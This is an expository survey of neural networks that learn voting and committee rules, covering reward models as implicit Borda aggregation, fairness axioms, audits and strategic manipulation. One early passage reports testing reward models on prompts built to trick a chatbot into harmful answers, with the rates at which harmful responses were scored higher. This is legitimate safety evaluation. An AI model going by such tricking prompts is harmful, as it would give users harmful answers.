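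Suppose three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. A majority prefers A to each alternative. But A's shares of the vote in the two comparisons add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while B's add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the reward model gives B the highest score. If the developer had left out C, A would have come first. So the people who choose which responses to compare influence the winner, as do those who recruit the raters.

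Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions, and most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 students each lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20 each gain 50. Including it would raise average utility by 9.2, but four out of five comparisons would go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Anil and Bao's networks avoid this problem only because the researchers specify the distribution of utilities in advance. The Borda order and the average-utility order do agree if people's departures from the average are random in the same way for every response.

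One experiment in the paper resembles the mixture of AV and CC. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the reward model is not given the standard used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, one trained only on helpfulness 52.4%, and one trained on both 25.1%, a balance nobody had chosen. A version that estimates a range of scores for each response and uses the low end reduced the rate to 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower than the standard combined model's.

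### Changing the loss to change the rule

An and Du argue more generally that loss functions act as implicit aggregation rules. If so, a developer could choose the voting rule by choosing the loss. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, try this for Kemeny and Copeland. Let Δ be the difference between the scores of two responses, and let *y* be 1 if the rater prefers the first and −1 otherwise. Write *g* = σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2, where a smaller τ makes the curve steeper. Their losses are then

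soft Kemeny = 1/2 − *yg*

soft Copeland = −*y* tanh(β*g*) + (λ/2)Δ²

where β controls how quickly the second curve flattens and λ is a penalty on large differences between scores.

As τ shrinks, the first loss approaches 0 when the scores order a pair as the rater did and 1 when they do not. The total loss then counts disagreements, which Kemeny minimises. An and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores give a Kemeny ranking in this limit if the model can represent one. With the five raters above, the order A, B, C has the fewest disagreements, so A replaces B at the top even though the raters' answers are the same.

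The result for Copeland is weaker because the proof covers only one pair of responses at a time, showing that the one a majority prefers gets the higher score. It does not cover the whole set, where majorities can conflict, and the formula suggests that the loss does not lead to Copeland there. When β is large and λ is small, the loss is about −1 for an agreement and 1 for a disagreement, so it counts disagreements just as Kemeny does. When λ is large, the score differences stay small, so the loss is nearly linear and the scores become proportional to each response's net votes across all comparisons, which gives the Borda order.

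An and colleagues report that soft Copeland finds the Copeland winner when majorities are stable and is less reliable near ties. But Copeland and Kemeny pick the same winner whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so success in those cases cannot show which rule the loss follows. The experiments did not involve a language model; they used artificial preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, each with its own freely adjustable score.

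Training a large model with the Kemeny loss may also be difficult. The loss is almost flat when two scores are far apart, even if they are in the wrong order, so a confident mistake produces little correction. The standard loss still produces a large correction for such mistakes, which gives engineers a practical reason to prefer it, whatever they think of Borda.

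## What a learned rule can promise about fairness

Claims about the fairness of learned rules come in three strengths. The strongest concern properties that a network's design guarantees in every election, whatever its weights. Most of the designs above guarantee anonymity in this way, and one also guarantees neutrality. Weaker claims rest on training with a loss function that penalises violations of a property such as proportionality, which makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. The weakest claims rest only on running the trained network on sampled elections and counting the violations.

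### What a group of voters can claim

The main fairness axioms for approval ballots concern groups of voters who agree. With *n* voters and *k* seats, each seat corresponds to *n*/*k* voters. A group can claim ℓ seats if it has at least ℓ*n*/*k* members and they all approve at least ℓ candidates in common. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that at least one member of every such group approves at least ℓ of the winners. Justified representation (JR) requires this only for ℓ = 1, so it guarantees only that at least one member of each such group approves a winner.

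Caiata and colleagues give an example with ten voters and five seats, so every two voters correspond to one seat. Six voters approve candidates 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The other four all approve 2, 3 and 4, and each also approves a different one of 6, 7, 8 and 9, plus a fifth candidate who doesn't affect the example. If 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 win, every voter approves at least one winner, so the committee satisfies JR. But the group of four can claim two seats, and each member approves only one winner, so the committee violates EJR. Replacing candidate 5 with candidate 4 fixes this by giving all four voters a second winner.

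AV elects the committee that breaks EJR, because its members have the most approvals. CC may elect it too, since each of the ten voters approves at least one member. PAV does not elect it, because it scores 17.7 points and the repaired committee scores 18.5.

AV can even break JR. Suppose that, in the earlier election with 100 voters and three seats, 66 voters approve *a*, *b* and *c*, and the other 34 approve only *d*. A seat corresponds to 33.3 voters, so *d*'s supporters can claim one, but AV gives all three seats to the majority. CC always satisfies JR but can break EJR. If 67 voters approve *a*, *b* and *c*, 32 approve *d* and one approves *e*, the majority can claim two seats, but CC gives it only one.

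PAV always satisfies EJR when costs are equal. Suppose a group can claim ℓ seats but all its members have fewer than ℓ winners. Then some candidate they all approve has no seat. Adding that candidate would raise the PAV score by at least 1/ℓ for each of at least ℓ*n*/*k* voters, or at least *n*/*k* in total. One of the *k* old members must then leave to restore the committee's size. A voter with *r* winners contributes a loss of 1/*r* if any one of them is removed, so the losses from removing each member separately add up to at most *n*. The new member accounts for at least *n*/*k* of that total, so removing some old member lowers the score by at most (*n* − *n*/*k*)/*k*. The swap therefore raises the PAV score by at least *n*/*k*², so PAV could not have chosen the original committee. The same argument shows that CC satisfies JR.

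### What PAV loses when costs differ

The proof swaps one candidate for another, which may not be possible when their prices differ. When projects have costs, a group can claim any set of projects that all its members approve and that its share of the budget would cover. EJR requires that at least one member gets as many approved projects as the group can claim.

Suppose the budget is 100 and there are 100 voters. Half of them approve two benches that cost 1 each and a swimming pool that costs 48. The others form ten groups of five, and each group approves its own project, which costs 9. PAV funds the benches and the ten small projects, for a score of 125. Funding the pool would leave room for only five of the small projects and give a score of about 117. The voters who approve the pool can claim all three of their projects, which together cost half the budget, but they get only the benches,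 which use 2 of the 92 units spent.

The method of equal shares funds all three projects. Each voter gets 1 unit, and each supporter pays 0.02 per bench and 0.96 for the pool. So even a perfect imitation of PAV would not guarantee EJR when a city's projects have different prices.

### Why agreement with PAV is not enough

With equal costs, a network could agree with PAV in almost every election and still fail the groups that EJR protects. Suppose AV and PAV elect the same committee in 990 of 1,000 elections, and the other ten resemble the ten-voter example. A network that has learned AV instead of PAV then agrees with PAV 99% of the time but breaks EJR in all ten elections where the rules differ. Even in those ten, four of its five seats match PAV's.

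AV and PAV often elect similar committees. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible), Caiata and colleagues found an average difference of 0.065 between AV and PAV committees, and 0.714 between PAV and random committees. On the Warsaw budgets, the averages of the network trained on PAV were closer to AV's than to PAV's. A test of whether a network has learned PAV's fairness should therefore concentrate on elections with a large, united minority.

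### High accuracy, broken axioms

Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested whether networks that copy a one-winner rule also satisfy the axioms that the rule satisfies. They trained three kinds of network on plurality, Borda and Copeland, using four sources of artificial rankings. The first was a multilayer perceptron, and the second was a convolutional network, a design for images, which takes the ballots as a grid. The third converts each ranking into a vector, as if it were a word, and averages the vectors, so it is anonymous by construction.

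They then checked five axioms:

- Anonymity and neutrality have the same meaning as before.
- The Condorcet principle requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner, and nobody else, whenever there is one.
- The Pareto principle bars a candidate from winning if every voter prefers some other particular candidate.
- Independence requires that if a winner beats a loser, the loser still doesn't win after voters change their ballots, as long as every voter keeps those two candidates in the same order.

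All three target rules always satisfy anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle, and all three sometimes violate independence.

The networks did worst on neutrality. The word-based network missed plurality's exact set of winners in only 4.6% of elections with random rankings, but it broke neutrality in 19.5%. The other two networks also fell well short of anonymity. All the networks satisfied the Pareto principle in every test. Some networks trained on plurality satisfied the Condorcet principle more often than plurality does, which fits the drift towards Borda in earlier experiments.

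The neutrality test is stricter than the accuracy test, as Hornischer and Terzopoulou acknowledge. For each election, they tried 50 random renamings of the candidates and recorded a violation if any of them changed the outcome. If the network's 4.6% error rate were spread evenly across elections, more than 90% of them would fail this test. The errors must therefore be concentrated in a minority of elections, probably close ones. Still, in about one election in five, the order in which an official lists the candidates could change who wins.

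Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that adding examples of neutrality to the training set didn't improve neutrality more reliably than adding the same number of new elections. They made the examples by copying solved elections, renaming the candidates and renaming the winners to match. They also varied the proportion of these copies in each batch of training data. Where the proportion affected neutrality, using no copies almost always gave the best results.

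One likely reason is that the networks can already learn this symmetry from random elections. When every ranking is equally likely, a renamed election is as likely to appear as the original, and a neutral rule gives it the same label with the names changed. A new election is therefore as useful for learning the symmetry as a renamed copy, and it also provides new ballots. Renaming would still help a researcher who has only a few real elections, because replacing 90% of the elections with renamed copies barely reduced the accuracy of two of the networks.

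### Training on the axioms themselves

Hornischer and Terzopoulou had more success when they dropped the target rule and penalised violations of the axioms directly. For anonymity, the loss measures how much the network's output changes when voters trade places. For the Pareto principle, it adds up the outputs for candidates who should not win. Another loss penalises electing nobody, because a network with no winners would satisfy several axioms trivially. No network can always satisfy anonymity, the Pareto principle and independence together, because Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out such a voting rule.

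They also made the networks neutral by running each one on every possible renaming of the candidates, changing the names back and averaging the outputs. With five candidates, this takes 120 runs. The table shows the percentage of elections with random rankings in which each rule satisfied each axiom. Stable Voting is a recent rule based on the sizes of head-to-head majorities.

| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Pareto | Independence |
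|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 100 | 28.5 |
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 100 | 37.2 |
| Copeland | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28.0 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 39.5 |
| Convolutional network | 85.2 | 67.2 | 92.0 | 100 | 39.5 |
| Word-based network | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 100 | 41.8 |
| Word-based network, averaged | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 41.2 |

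The averaged word-based network does about as well overall as the best of the known rules. Stable Voting's mean across the five axioms is one percentage point higher in this table, but the network is 0.4 points ahead when Hornischer and Terzopoulou average five repetitions of the test. Differences this small are close to the sampling error. With 400 elections per axiom, the independence figures alone have a standard error of about 2.5 points.

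These scores are similar, but the guarantees behind them are very different. Stable Voting satisfies four of the axioms on every profile. The network satisfies anonymity and neutrality by construction, but its perfect Pareto score has only been measured. It fails to elect the Condorcet winner in about one of every 30 profiles that have one. Further training raised its Condorcet score to 100% in the sample, but its independence score fell from 46% to 32%, even though the last round of training also penalised violations of independence.

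The network is a new rule in the sense that it picks different winners from each known rule in the comparison in at least about 9% of elections. In one election with eight voters, it elects *a*, although *b* wins under Copeland, Stable Voting and Borda (by 21 points to 20). The network scores *a* at 0.51 and *b* at 0.49, and any candidate above 0.5 wins. Those two scores are the only explanation anyone could give *b*'s supporters for the loss.

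### Committees that break the fewest axioms

Caiata and colleagues applied a similar idea to committees. For each artificial election, their program checked every possible committee against 13 axioms and used the committee that violated the fewest as the training label. The elections had 50 voters and five to seven candidates, and each voter approved as many candidates as there were seats. The axioms included JR, EJR and the core, a stronger version of EJR. Others favoured majorities, such as requiring the election of a Condorcet committee, in which every member beats every non-member head to head.

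The table shows how often rules broke these axioms with seven candidates, averaged over all committee sizes and 17 sources of artificial elections. "<0.05%" means the rule broke the axiom in a few elections.

| Rule | All 13 axioms | Condorcet committee | JR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on all 13 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Network trained on six | 3.8% | 20.0% | <0.05% | <0.05% |
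| Borda | 2.1% | 12.5% | <0.05% | <0.05% |
| AV | 3.9% | 25.4% | <0.05% | <0.05% |
| PAV | 4.3% | 30.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 4.9% | 35.1% | 0 | 0 |
| CC | 19.5% | 75.6% | 0 | 8.4% |
| Random committee | 23.7% | 84.5% | 4.9% | 12.5% |
| Fewest violations possible | 0.9% | 3.6% | 0 | <0.05% |

The network trained on all 13 axioms has the lowest average violation rate of any practical rule. Caiata and colleagues also trained a network on only six axioms, chosen because satisfying them implies satisfying the other seven. It did worse even on those six, violating them 6.9% of the time compared with 2.8% for the network trained on all 13. When no committee in an election can satisfy a demanding axiom, training labels based on the simpler axioms can still distinguish good committees from bad.

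The average depends heavily on the choice of axioms, because majority axioms and proportionality axioms can conflict. In the ten-voter example, the Condorcet committee (candidates 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9) breaks EJR and the core, while every other committee breaks the Condorcet axiom and a second majority axiom. The Condorcet committee and the best of the others therefore tie, each breaking two of the 13 axioms. The tie is broken alphabetically after the candidates are randomly renamed, so chance determines whether the network learns to give the minority its second seat. PAV's average is worse than the network's mainly because PAV favors the minority in such conflicts.

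The JR rates are low partly because the test is easy. When voters approve four of seven candidates and the committee has four seats, every voter must approve at least one winner. No committee of four, five or six can break JR in these experiments, so half of the committee sizes with seven candidates always add zeros to the average.

A network of this design cannot guarantee JR, however long it trains, because it receives only head-to-head winners, head-to-head vote shares and rank frequencies. Suppose eight voters elect two of four candidates. In one election, four voters favour A and B and the other four favour C and D. In a second, the sides favour A and C against B and D, and in a third, A and D against B and C. In each election, all voters rank their two favourites above the other two candidates, and the four voters on each side use all four such rankings. Every head-to-head contest is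 then a tie and every candidate appears twice in every position, so the network receives identical inputs in all three elections and must elect the same pair. Whichever pair it picks, in one of the elections both winners are the favourites of the same four voters, and the other four get neither of their favourites, although JR entitles them to one.

### Where the trained networks do worse

For the results with seven candidates, Caiata and colleagues trained networks separately for each source of elections and tested them on new elections from the same source. In these tests, the network trained on all 13 axioms matched or beat the known rules on every artificial source. Most rules broke more axioms when the ballots had a strong structure, such as when all voters ranked the candidates identically, because more of the axioms then applied. With completely random rankings, even the worst possible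 committee broke relatively few axioms.

The results were different on real ballots. Caiata and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of all the artificial sources and tested them on 56 profiles from PrefLib. The table shows the average violation rate across the 13 axioms.

| Rule | 5 candidates | 6 candidates | 7 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 8.1% | 11.7% | 10.2% |
| Borda | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
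| PAV | 4.4% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Favourites of one random voter | 10.4% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| Random committee | 25.5% | 19.2% | 30.3% |

Caiata and colleagues say that the network generalises well, noting that it beats random committees. But it would replace Borda and PAV, and in most of these comparisons it broke two to five times as many axioms as they did. With six or seven candidates, it did slightly worse than electing the favourites of one randomly chosen voter. It broke EJR in 4.2% of the seven-candidate elections, while AV, Borda and PAV never did. The gap is large, although the sample is small.

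Hornischer and Terzopoulou, crediting an anonymous reviewer, suggest that the source of elections matters more in this approach than in theirs, because here the network learns from solved examples rather than directly from the axioms. Their tests don't show whether training on the axioms avoids the problem, because they too trained and tested on the same artificial sources.

A simpler rule gets most of the network's benefit. Caiata and colleagues also searched for better scoring rules by making small random changes to Borda's points and keeping the promising ones. For three seats and seven candidates, the search produced 1, 0.77, 0.71, 0.24, 0.16, 0.08 and 0 points. Averaged over all committee sizes, the rules found this way had a violation rate of about 1.9%, compared with 2.2% for Borda on the same elections. That is close to the network's 1.7%, which comes from a slightly different set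 of tests. A scoring rule is also anonymous and neutral, apart from ties, and anyone can check its result by hand.

### Removing the reward for staying at home

Under some rules, a voter can get a better result by not voting. Theorists call this the no-show paradox, and a rule that always avoids it satisfies participation. This axiom is harder to train for than JR, because checking it requires comparing an election with the same election minus one voter.

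Matone and colleagues started with their trained DeepVoting networks, which give each candidate a probability of winning, and trained them further with an added penalty. For each election, their program removes the 44 voters one at a time and runs the network again. It then looks for the voter who gains most by staying at home, measured by the increase in the probability that one of that voter's top few candidates wins. (As printed, the formula has the two outcomes the wrong way round and would penalise votes that help the voter, which is presumably a misprint.)

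On 1,056 new elections, the average penalty for the Copeland network fell from 0.222 to zero, to four decimal places. The network still imitated Copeland closely, putting only about 3% of the probability on the wrong candidates. The plurality network's penalty fell from 0.071 to zero, but the share of probability it put on the wrong candidates rose from almost nothing to about 16%, even though no voter ever gains by staying at home under exact plurality.

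A zero penalty is weak evidence that a rule is good. Even a rule that ignores the ballots would have no penalty, because no voter could gain by staying at home. The network trained on single transferable vote had no penalty even before the extra training, but it found the right winner only 10.6% of the time, barely more often than guessing among 11 candidates.

The result for Copeland also cannot hold for every profile. Matone and colleagues cite a theorem that no rule can satisfy both participation and the Condorcet principle with at least four candidates and 12 voters. If the network always elected the Condorcet winner, a voter in some profile would therefore do better by staying at home. For this reason, they describe the immunity as empirical. They also cite research finding that the paradox arises in only about 4% of profiles, so a test needs many elections to provide much evidence about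 it.

### What an audit can establish

An audit samples elections, runs the network on them and checks each outcome against an axiom. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of finding no violations in 1,000 independent elections is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. Finding none therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%. For the 400 elections that Hornischer and Terzopoulou used per axiom, the limit would be about 0.75%.

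These limits hold only for elections from the same source as the sample. The network that broke EJR in 0.1% of artificial elections broke it in 4.2% of real ones. The limits can also be misleading if the axiom rarely applies. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 sampled elections contain a group whose claim the network could plausibly fail to meet. An audit that finds no violations then shows only that the network fails in less than about 6% of such elections. Hornischer and Terzopoulou partly avoid this problem by sampling only elections to which the axiom applies.

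A useful audit would therefore draw elections from several sources, including real ballots, and report how many of them tested the axiom. It should also include elections designed to expose violations, such as ones where a united minority has just enough members to be entitled to a second seat. One violation proves that the rule breaks the axiom, but a rule that passes every test could still fail in an election the audit didn't include.

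Checking even one outcome can be hard. For JR, a program only has to count each losing candidate's supporters who approve of no winner and see whether any count reaches *n*/*k*. For EJR, it may have to search hundreds of millions of sets of candidates to find a group with an unmet claim. Checking whether a committee satisfies EJR is coNP-complete, so a violation is easy to confirm once someone identifies the group, but no known method can quickly certify in every case that no such group exists.

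### Checking the outcome instead of the network

A city that checks every outcome before accepting it doesn't need to prove anything about the network. EJR is hard to check, but a stricter condition called EJR+ is easy. A committee fails EJR+ if, for some losing candidate and some ℓ, at least ℓ*n*/*k* of the candidate's supporters each approve fewer than ℓ winners. Any group with an unmet claim under EJR must all support some losing candidate, so a committee that passes this check also satisfies EJR. With 36 candidates and ten seats, the check takes 260 counts, one for each of the 26 losing candidates and each of the ten values of ℓ. The committee in the ten-voter example fails the check because candidate 4 has four supporters who each approve fewer than two winners.

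If the network's committee fails the check, the program can repair it with the swap from the PAV proof. It adds the losing candidate that the check found and removes the member whose departure lowers the PAV score least. Each swap raises the score by at least *n*/*k*², and the score has a maximum, so the swaps must end. With ten seats, there are at most 292. The final committee satisfies EJR whatever the network proposed, just as running the greedy algorithm alongside a network guarantees a minimum score.

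This guarantee depends on equal costs, because the repair swaps one candidate for another. When projects have different costs, a city could still check the claims of groups and fall back on a proportional rule such as equal shares if the network's bundle fails the check. Averaging over renamings, which makes a network neutral, is also practical only for short lists, because five candidates can be renamed in 120 ways but 36 projects can be renamed in about 4 × 10⁴¹.

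The researchers are cautious about where to use learned rules. Matone and colleagues agree that running the known rule directly may be better in many cases, and suggest applications such as recommender systems, where people may accept a rule that is harder to explain. Caiata and colleagues say their networks are too opaque for settings where interpretability and reliability are vital, which surely include public elections. A network could still propose a committee in those settings, and a public procedure could check it and, if necessary, repair it. Anyone with access to the anonymised ballots could then repeat the 260 counts.

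## Strategic voting against a learned rule

A public check of the outcome takes the ballots as given, but voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. In the earlier example where three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A, Borda elects B by 7 points to 6. If one of A's supporters moves B to last place, B drops to 6 points and ties with A, who wins if ties are broken alphabetically. Such misreporting is called manipulation, and a rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by it.

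### Why training cannot remove manipulation

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that almost no voting rule is strategyproof, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the same result. Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, states the theorem for rules that take a ranking from every voter and always return exactly one winner. If there are at least three candidates, each of whom wins on some profile, and the rule is strategyproof, then it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

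A network with fixed weights is a rule of this kind, as long as the program elects the candidate with the highest score and breaks ties in a fixed order. More training changes the weights and therefore the rule, but the theorem applies to the new rule too. An anonymous network with two or more voters cannot have a dictator, so if at least three candidates can win, some voter can manipulate it on some profile.

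Changing the ballots from rankings to scores doesn't rule out strategic voting, because Gibbard's theorem covers every non-trivial procedure that doesn't use chance. The theorem doesn't apply if the winner is drawn at random from the network's probabilities, but a related result shows that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of rules that each either depend on a single voter's ballot or allow only two outcomes. One example is electing the favourite of a randomly chosen voter.

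The theorem needs only one profile on which one voter can gain. Training could still make such profiles rarer, or the gains smaller.

### Approval ballots and committees

Approval ballots leave more room for strategyproof rules if voters have only two levels of preference. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, notes that AV is strategyproof for committees of fixed size if voters want as many approved winners as possible and ties are broken in a fixed order. Approving a candidate changes only that candidate's total, so a voter cannot gain by withholding approval from a candidate they like or approving one they don't. The argument fails for a voter who approves both *a* and *b* but much prefers *a*, since dropping *b* may help *a* win the last seat.

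It also fails when projects have different costs. Suppose the budget is 3, a swimming pool costs 3 and three benches cost 1 each. Eight voters approve only the pool, two approve all three benches, and one approves only the first bench. AV funds the pool, which has 8 approvals, while the benches have 7 in total. If the last voter instead approves all three benches, the benches win 9 to 8 and that voter gets the first bench. Exact AV is therefore not strategyproof on city budgets like Warsaw's.

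CC is strategyproof in a narrower sense, whatever the projects cost. If ties are broken in a fixed order, a voter who only wants at least one approved project in the winning bundle never gains by misreporting. Suppose the voter reports truthfully and the winning bundle contains no project they approve. That bundle gets no point from the voter, so a different ballot cannot lower its score. Every bundle with an approved project already gets the voter's point, so a different ballot cannot raise its score either.

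A voter who wants as many of their approved projects as possible to win can gain by misreporting under CC. Suppose there are two seats, five voters approve only *a*, one approves *a* and *b*, one approves only *b*, and two approve only *c*. CC elects *a* and *c*, which represent eight voters, while *a* and *b* would represent seven. If the voter who approves *a* and *b* reports only *b*, both pairs appear to represent seven. An alphabetical tie-break then elects *a* and *b*, giving that voter two approved projects instead of one.

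PAV has the same weakness. Suppose there are two seats, two voters approve *a* and *b*, and two approve *a* and *c*. The pairs {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*} both score 5, and the tie-break favours {*a*, *c*}. If one of the first two voters reports only *b*, {*a*, *b*} scores 4.5 and {*a*, *c*} scores 4. That voter now gets both *a* and *b* instead of only *a*. This is called free riding, because the voter relies on others to elect a popular candidate and appears to be worse off than they are.

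Free riding can work without a tie. In an example from Peters with three seats, three voters approve *a*, *b* and *c*, and two approve *a*, *b* and *d*. PAV elects *a*, *b* and *c*, with a score of 8.5 against 8.17 for *a*, *b* and *d*. If one of the two voters who approve *d* reports only *d*, then *d* replaces *c*. With 1,000 copies of every ballot, one voter cannot change the result, but 501 of the 2,000 voters who approve *d* can change it together by reporting only *d*. In a large electorate, free riding therefore takes organisation, such as a campaign telling supporters not to waste approvals on projects that are certain to win.

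### Proportionality and strategyproofness conflict

No other proportional rule would avoid this problem entirely. Peters proved that with at least three seats, more candidates than seats and a number of voters divisible by the number of seats, no committee rule satisfies three weak conditions:

- Weak efficiency: the rule elects nobody without approvals if there are enough approved candidates to fill the seats.
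- Proportionality: if any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common, and at least *n*/*k* voters approve only *c*, then *c* wins.
- Strategyproofness: a voter cannot hide some approvals and thereby keep all the approved winners they would have had and gain another.

A computer search found the core of the proof, which a person can follow. It uses three voters, three seats and four candidates. Suppose the ballots are *ab*, *c* and *d*. Proportionality gives seats to *c* and *d*, and we can assume *a* gets the third.

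Peters shows that *d* must still win if the second voter approves *a* as well as *c*. The committee must also remain *a*, *c*, *d*, because otherwise the second voter would have only one approved winner and could get both *a* and *c* elected by hiding the approval for *a*.

Next, suppose the first voter approves only *b*. Then *b* and *d* must win. The third seat must go to *c*, because if it went to *a*, the first voter in the previous election, who approves *a* and *b*, could get both elected by hiding the approval for *a*. Repeating such steps leads to an election with ballots *ab*, *c* and *ad* and winners *a*, *b* and *c*. In that election, the third voter can hide the approval for *a*, which recreates the first election and gets both *a* and *d* elected. The rule is therefore not strategyproof.

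When the number of voters is not a multiple of the number of seats, the search found rules that satisfy the conditions in some small cases. But the conflict holds for every electorate of at least *k*² voters (100 voters for ten seats) if proportionality protects every group of more than *n*/(*k* + 1) voters who approve only *c*, whatever the other ballots are.

Elections with two seats need a separate theorem. With an even number of voters and at least four candidates, any rule that is weakly efficient and represents every large enough group of voters with identical ballots can sometimes be manipulated, though perhaps not by hiding approvals alone. With an odd number of voters, AV is strategyproof and satisfies justified representation.

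The theorem also applies to learned rules. If a program repairs a network's committees until they satisfy EJR, the resulting rule is proportional in Peters's sense. If that rule also elects candidates with no approvals only when it has to, then in some elections a voter can gain by not approving every candidate they support.

### What an imperfect copy can add

A network that imitates PAV perfectly is open to free riding, as PAV itself is. If a network imitates any rule imperfectly, it may also have weaknesses that the rule lacks. An and Du point out that small changes in the ballots can change the winner near the boundary between two outcomes. If the network misplaces that boundary, voters may gain from ballots that would not have helped them under the target rule.

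Attention pooling is one feature that may leave a learned rule open to strategic voting. Under exact approval voting (AV), an approval counts the same whatever else is on the ballot. The network of Fairstein and colleagues gives each ballot a weight that depends on its contents. Anonymity only requires identical ballots to have the same influence, so a voter might gain influence over one project by changing their answers on others. Training should push the network towards treating approvals equally, but the design does not guarantee it.

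As a partial safeguard, Li and colleagues penalize networks that take scores as input whenever raising a voter's score for a candidate would lower that candidate's chance of winning. Extra support sometimes hurts a candidate in this way under single transferable vote. In a network trained to copy that rule, the penalty reduced such cases without lowering accuracy. Eliminating such cases doesn't make a rule strategyproof. Extra support never hurts a candidate under Borda, but a single voter can still manipulate the result.

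### Networks that learn to manipulate

How often a voter benefits from manipulation depends on what the voter knows. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 multilayer perceptrons, in 26 sizes, to manipulate eight known single-winner rules. The elections had 5 to 21 voters, only one of them strategic, and 3 to 6 candidates.

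Each network received that voter's utilities and one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

- how many first places each candidate has
- the order of the candidates by first places
- who wins each head-to-head contest
- the margin in each contest
- the order of those margins by size
- who would win if everyone voted sincerely

The network then chose which ranking to submit, from 720 possibilities when there were six candidates. Holliday and colleagues measured the voter's gain in expected utility as a share of the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates. If the best is worth 0.9 and the worst 0.1, replacing a winner worth 0.5 with the best is a gain of 0.5. The measure can be negative, because a strategic ballot can make the result worse for the voter.

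Under two of the three probability models used to generate elections, large enough networks gained on average from voting strategically against all eight rules when given only the winner of each head-to-head contest. Adding the margins helped little, except against Borda and against Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. First-place counts were much less useful, and with six candidates they allowed a clear gain only against plurality.

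Plurality and especially Borda were easy to manipulate. The most resistant rules overall were maximin and Split Cycle. Split Cycle discards the narrowest victory in every cycle of head-to-head wins and elects whoever is then undefeated. In the third model, where voters and candidates are random points on a plane, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating maximin, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores.

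Single transferable vote was also hard to manipulate with limited information, although a voter who knew every ballot could gain more by manipulating it than by manipulating some other rules. The networks given only the sincere winner achieved 30–40% of the gain available to a fully informed voter. Against maximin and Split Cycle, networks with the same information had a negative or barely positive gain.

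Computational hardness did not reliably prevent strategic voting. Deciding whether a voter can get a chosen candidate elected under Nanson's rule is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, but the networks still learned to gain from voting strategically under that rule in two of the three models.

These results are discouraging for learned rules because Borda, one of the easiest rules for a network to copy, is also one of the easiest to manipulate, while maximin resists manipulation well but is much harder to copy. A poor copy of maximin may lose some of that resistance if it behaves like Borda when it errs. Holliday and colleagues tried to manipulate only exact rules, so this remains untested.

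### Training a rule against strategic voters

Li and colleagues tried to design a rule that resists strategic voting. Voters report a score for each candidate, within fixed limits. A strategy network converts a strategic voter's true utilities into reported scores, and a graph network acts as the voting rule and picks the winner.

In the three-candidate example from the discussion of welfare measures, a voter can gain by misreporting. Voter 1 values X, Y and Z at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the rule elects the candidate with the highest minimum score. With honest scores, Z wins with a minimum of 0.5. If voter 1 reports 1, 0 and 0, then Y and Z both have a minimum of 0, and X wins with 0.1. Voter 1's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while voter 3's falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

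The strategy network learns to minimise, for each strategic voter *i*,

loss = −Σ *p*(*c*) × *u*ᵢ(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is candidate *c*'s probability of winning and *u*ᵢ(*c*) is the voter's true utility for that candidate. When this loss updates the strategy network, the program holds the rule fixed and lets each voter's loss affect only that voter's ballot. The rule trains at the same time to maximise welfare as measured by the true utilities. On average, 20% of voters are strategic, and the rest report truthfully.

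Li and colleagues compared three levels of information, in which strategic voters know their own utilities only, everyone's utilities, or the result that honest voting would produce. As a demanding test of the trained rule, they also froze it and trained a new strategy network against it. This test matters for real elections because the rule has to be fixed before people vote.

When strategic voters had only private information, the frozen rule achieved higher welfare than a rule trained on honest votes in every setting. When everyone's utilities were public, it was resilient in six of nine combinations of dataset and welfare measure, but the rule trained on honest votes did better in some of the others. When strategic voters knew the honest result, the frozen rule was not consistently resilient, and voters could still exploit it. Welfare stayed high at all three levels of information if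 the rule could keep training alongside the strategic voters. An organiser could approximate this by retraining the rule after each election, but voters would then face a rule that changes in response to their votes.

### Why surviving one attacker proves little

The differences between these settings suggest that some of the attackers were weak. An attacker who knows everyone's true utilities and can run the frozen rule can work out the result of honest voting, so an ideal attacker with public utilities should do at least as well as one who is told that result. If the rule held up better against the attackers with public utilities, those attackers probably didn't make full use of what they knew.

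The attacker with private information was also small, with 13,729 weights. Holliday and colleagues found that some rules require larger networks to manipulate than others. If a small attacker fails, the rule may therefore be resistant to manipulation, or the network may be too small.

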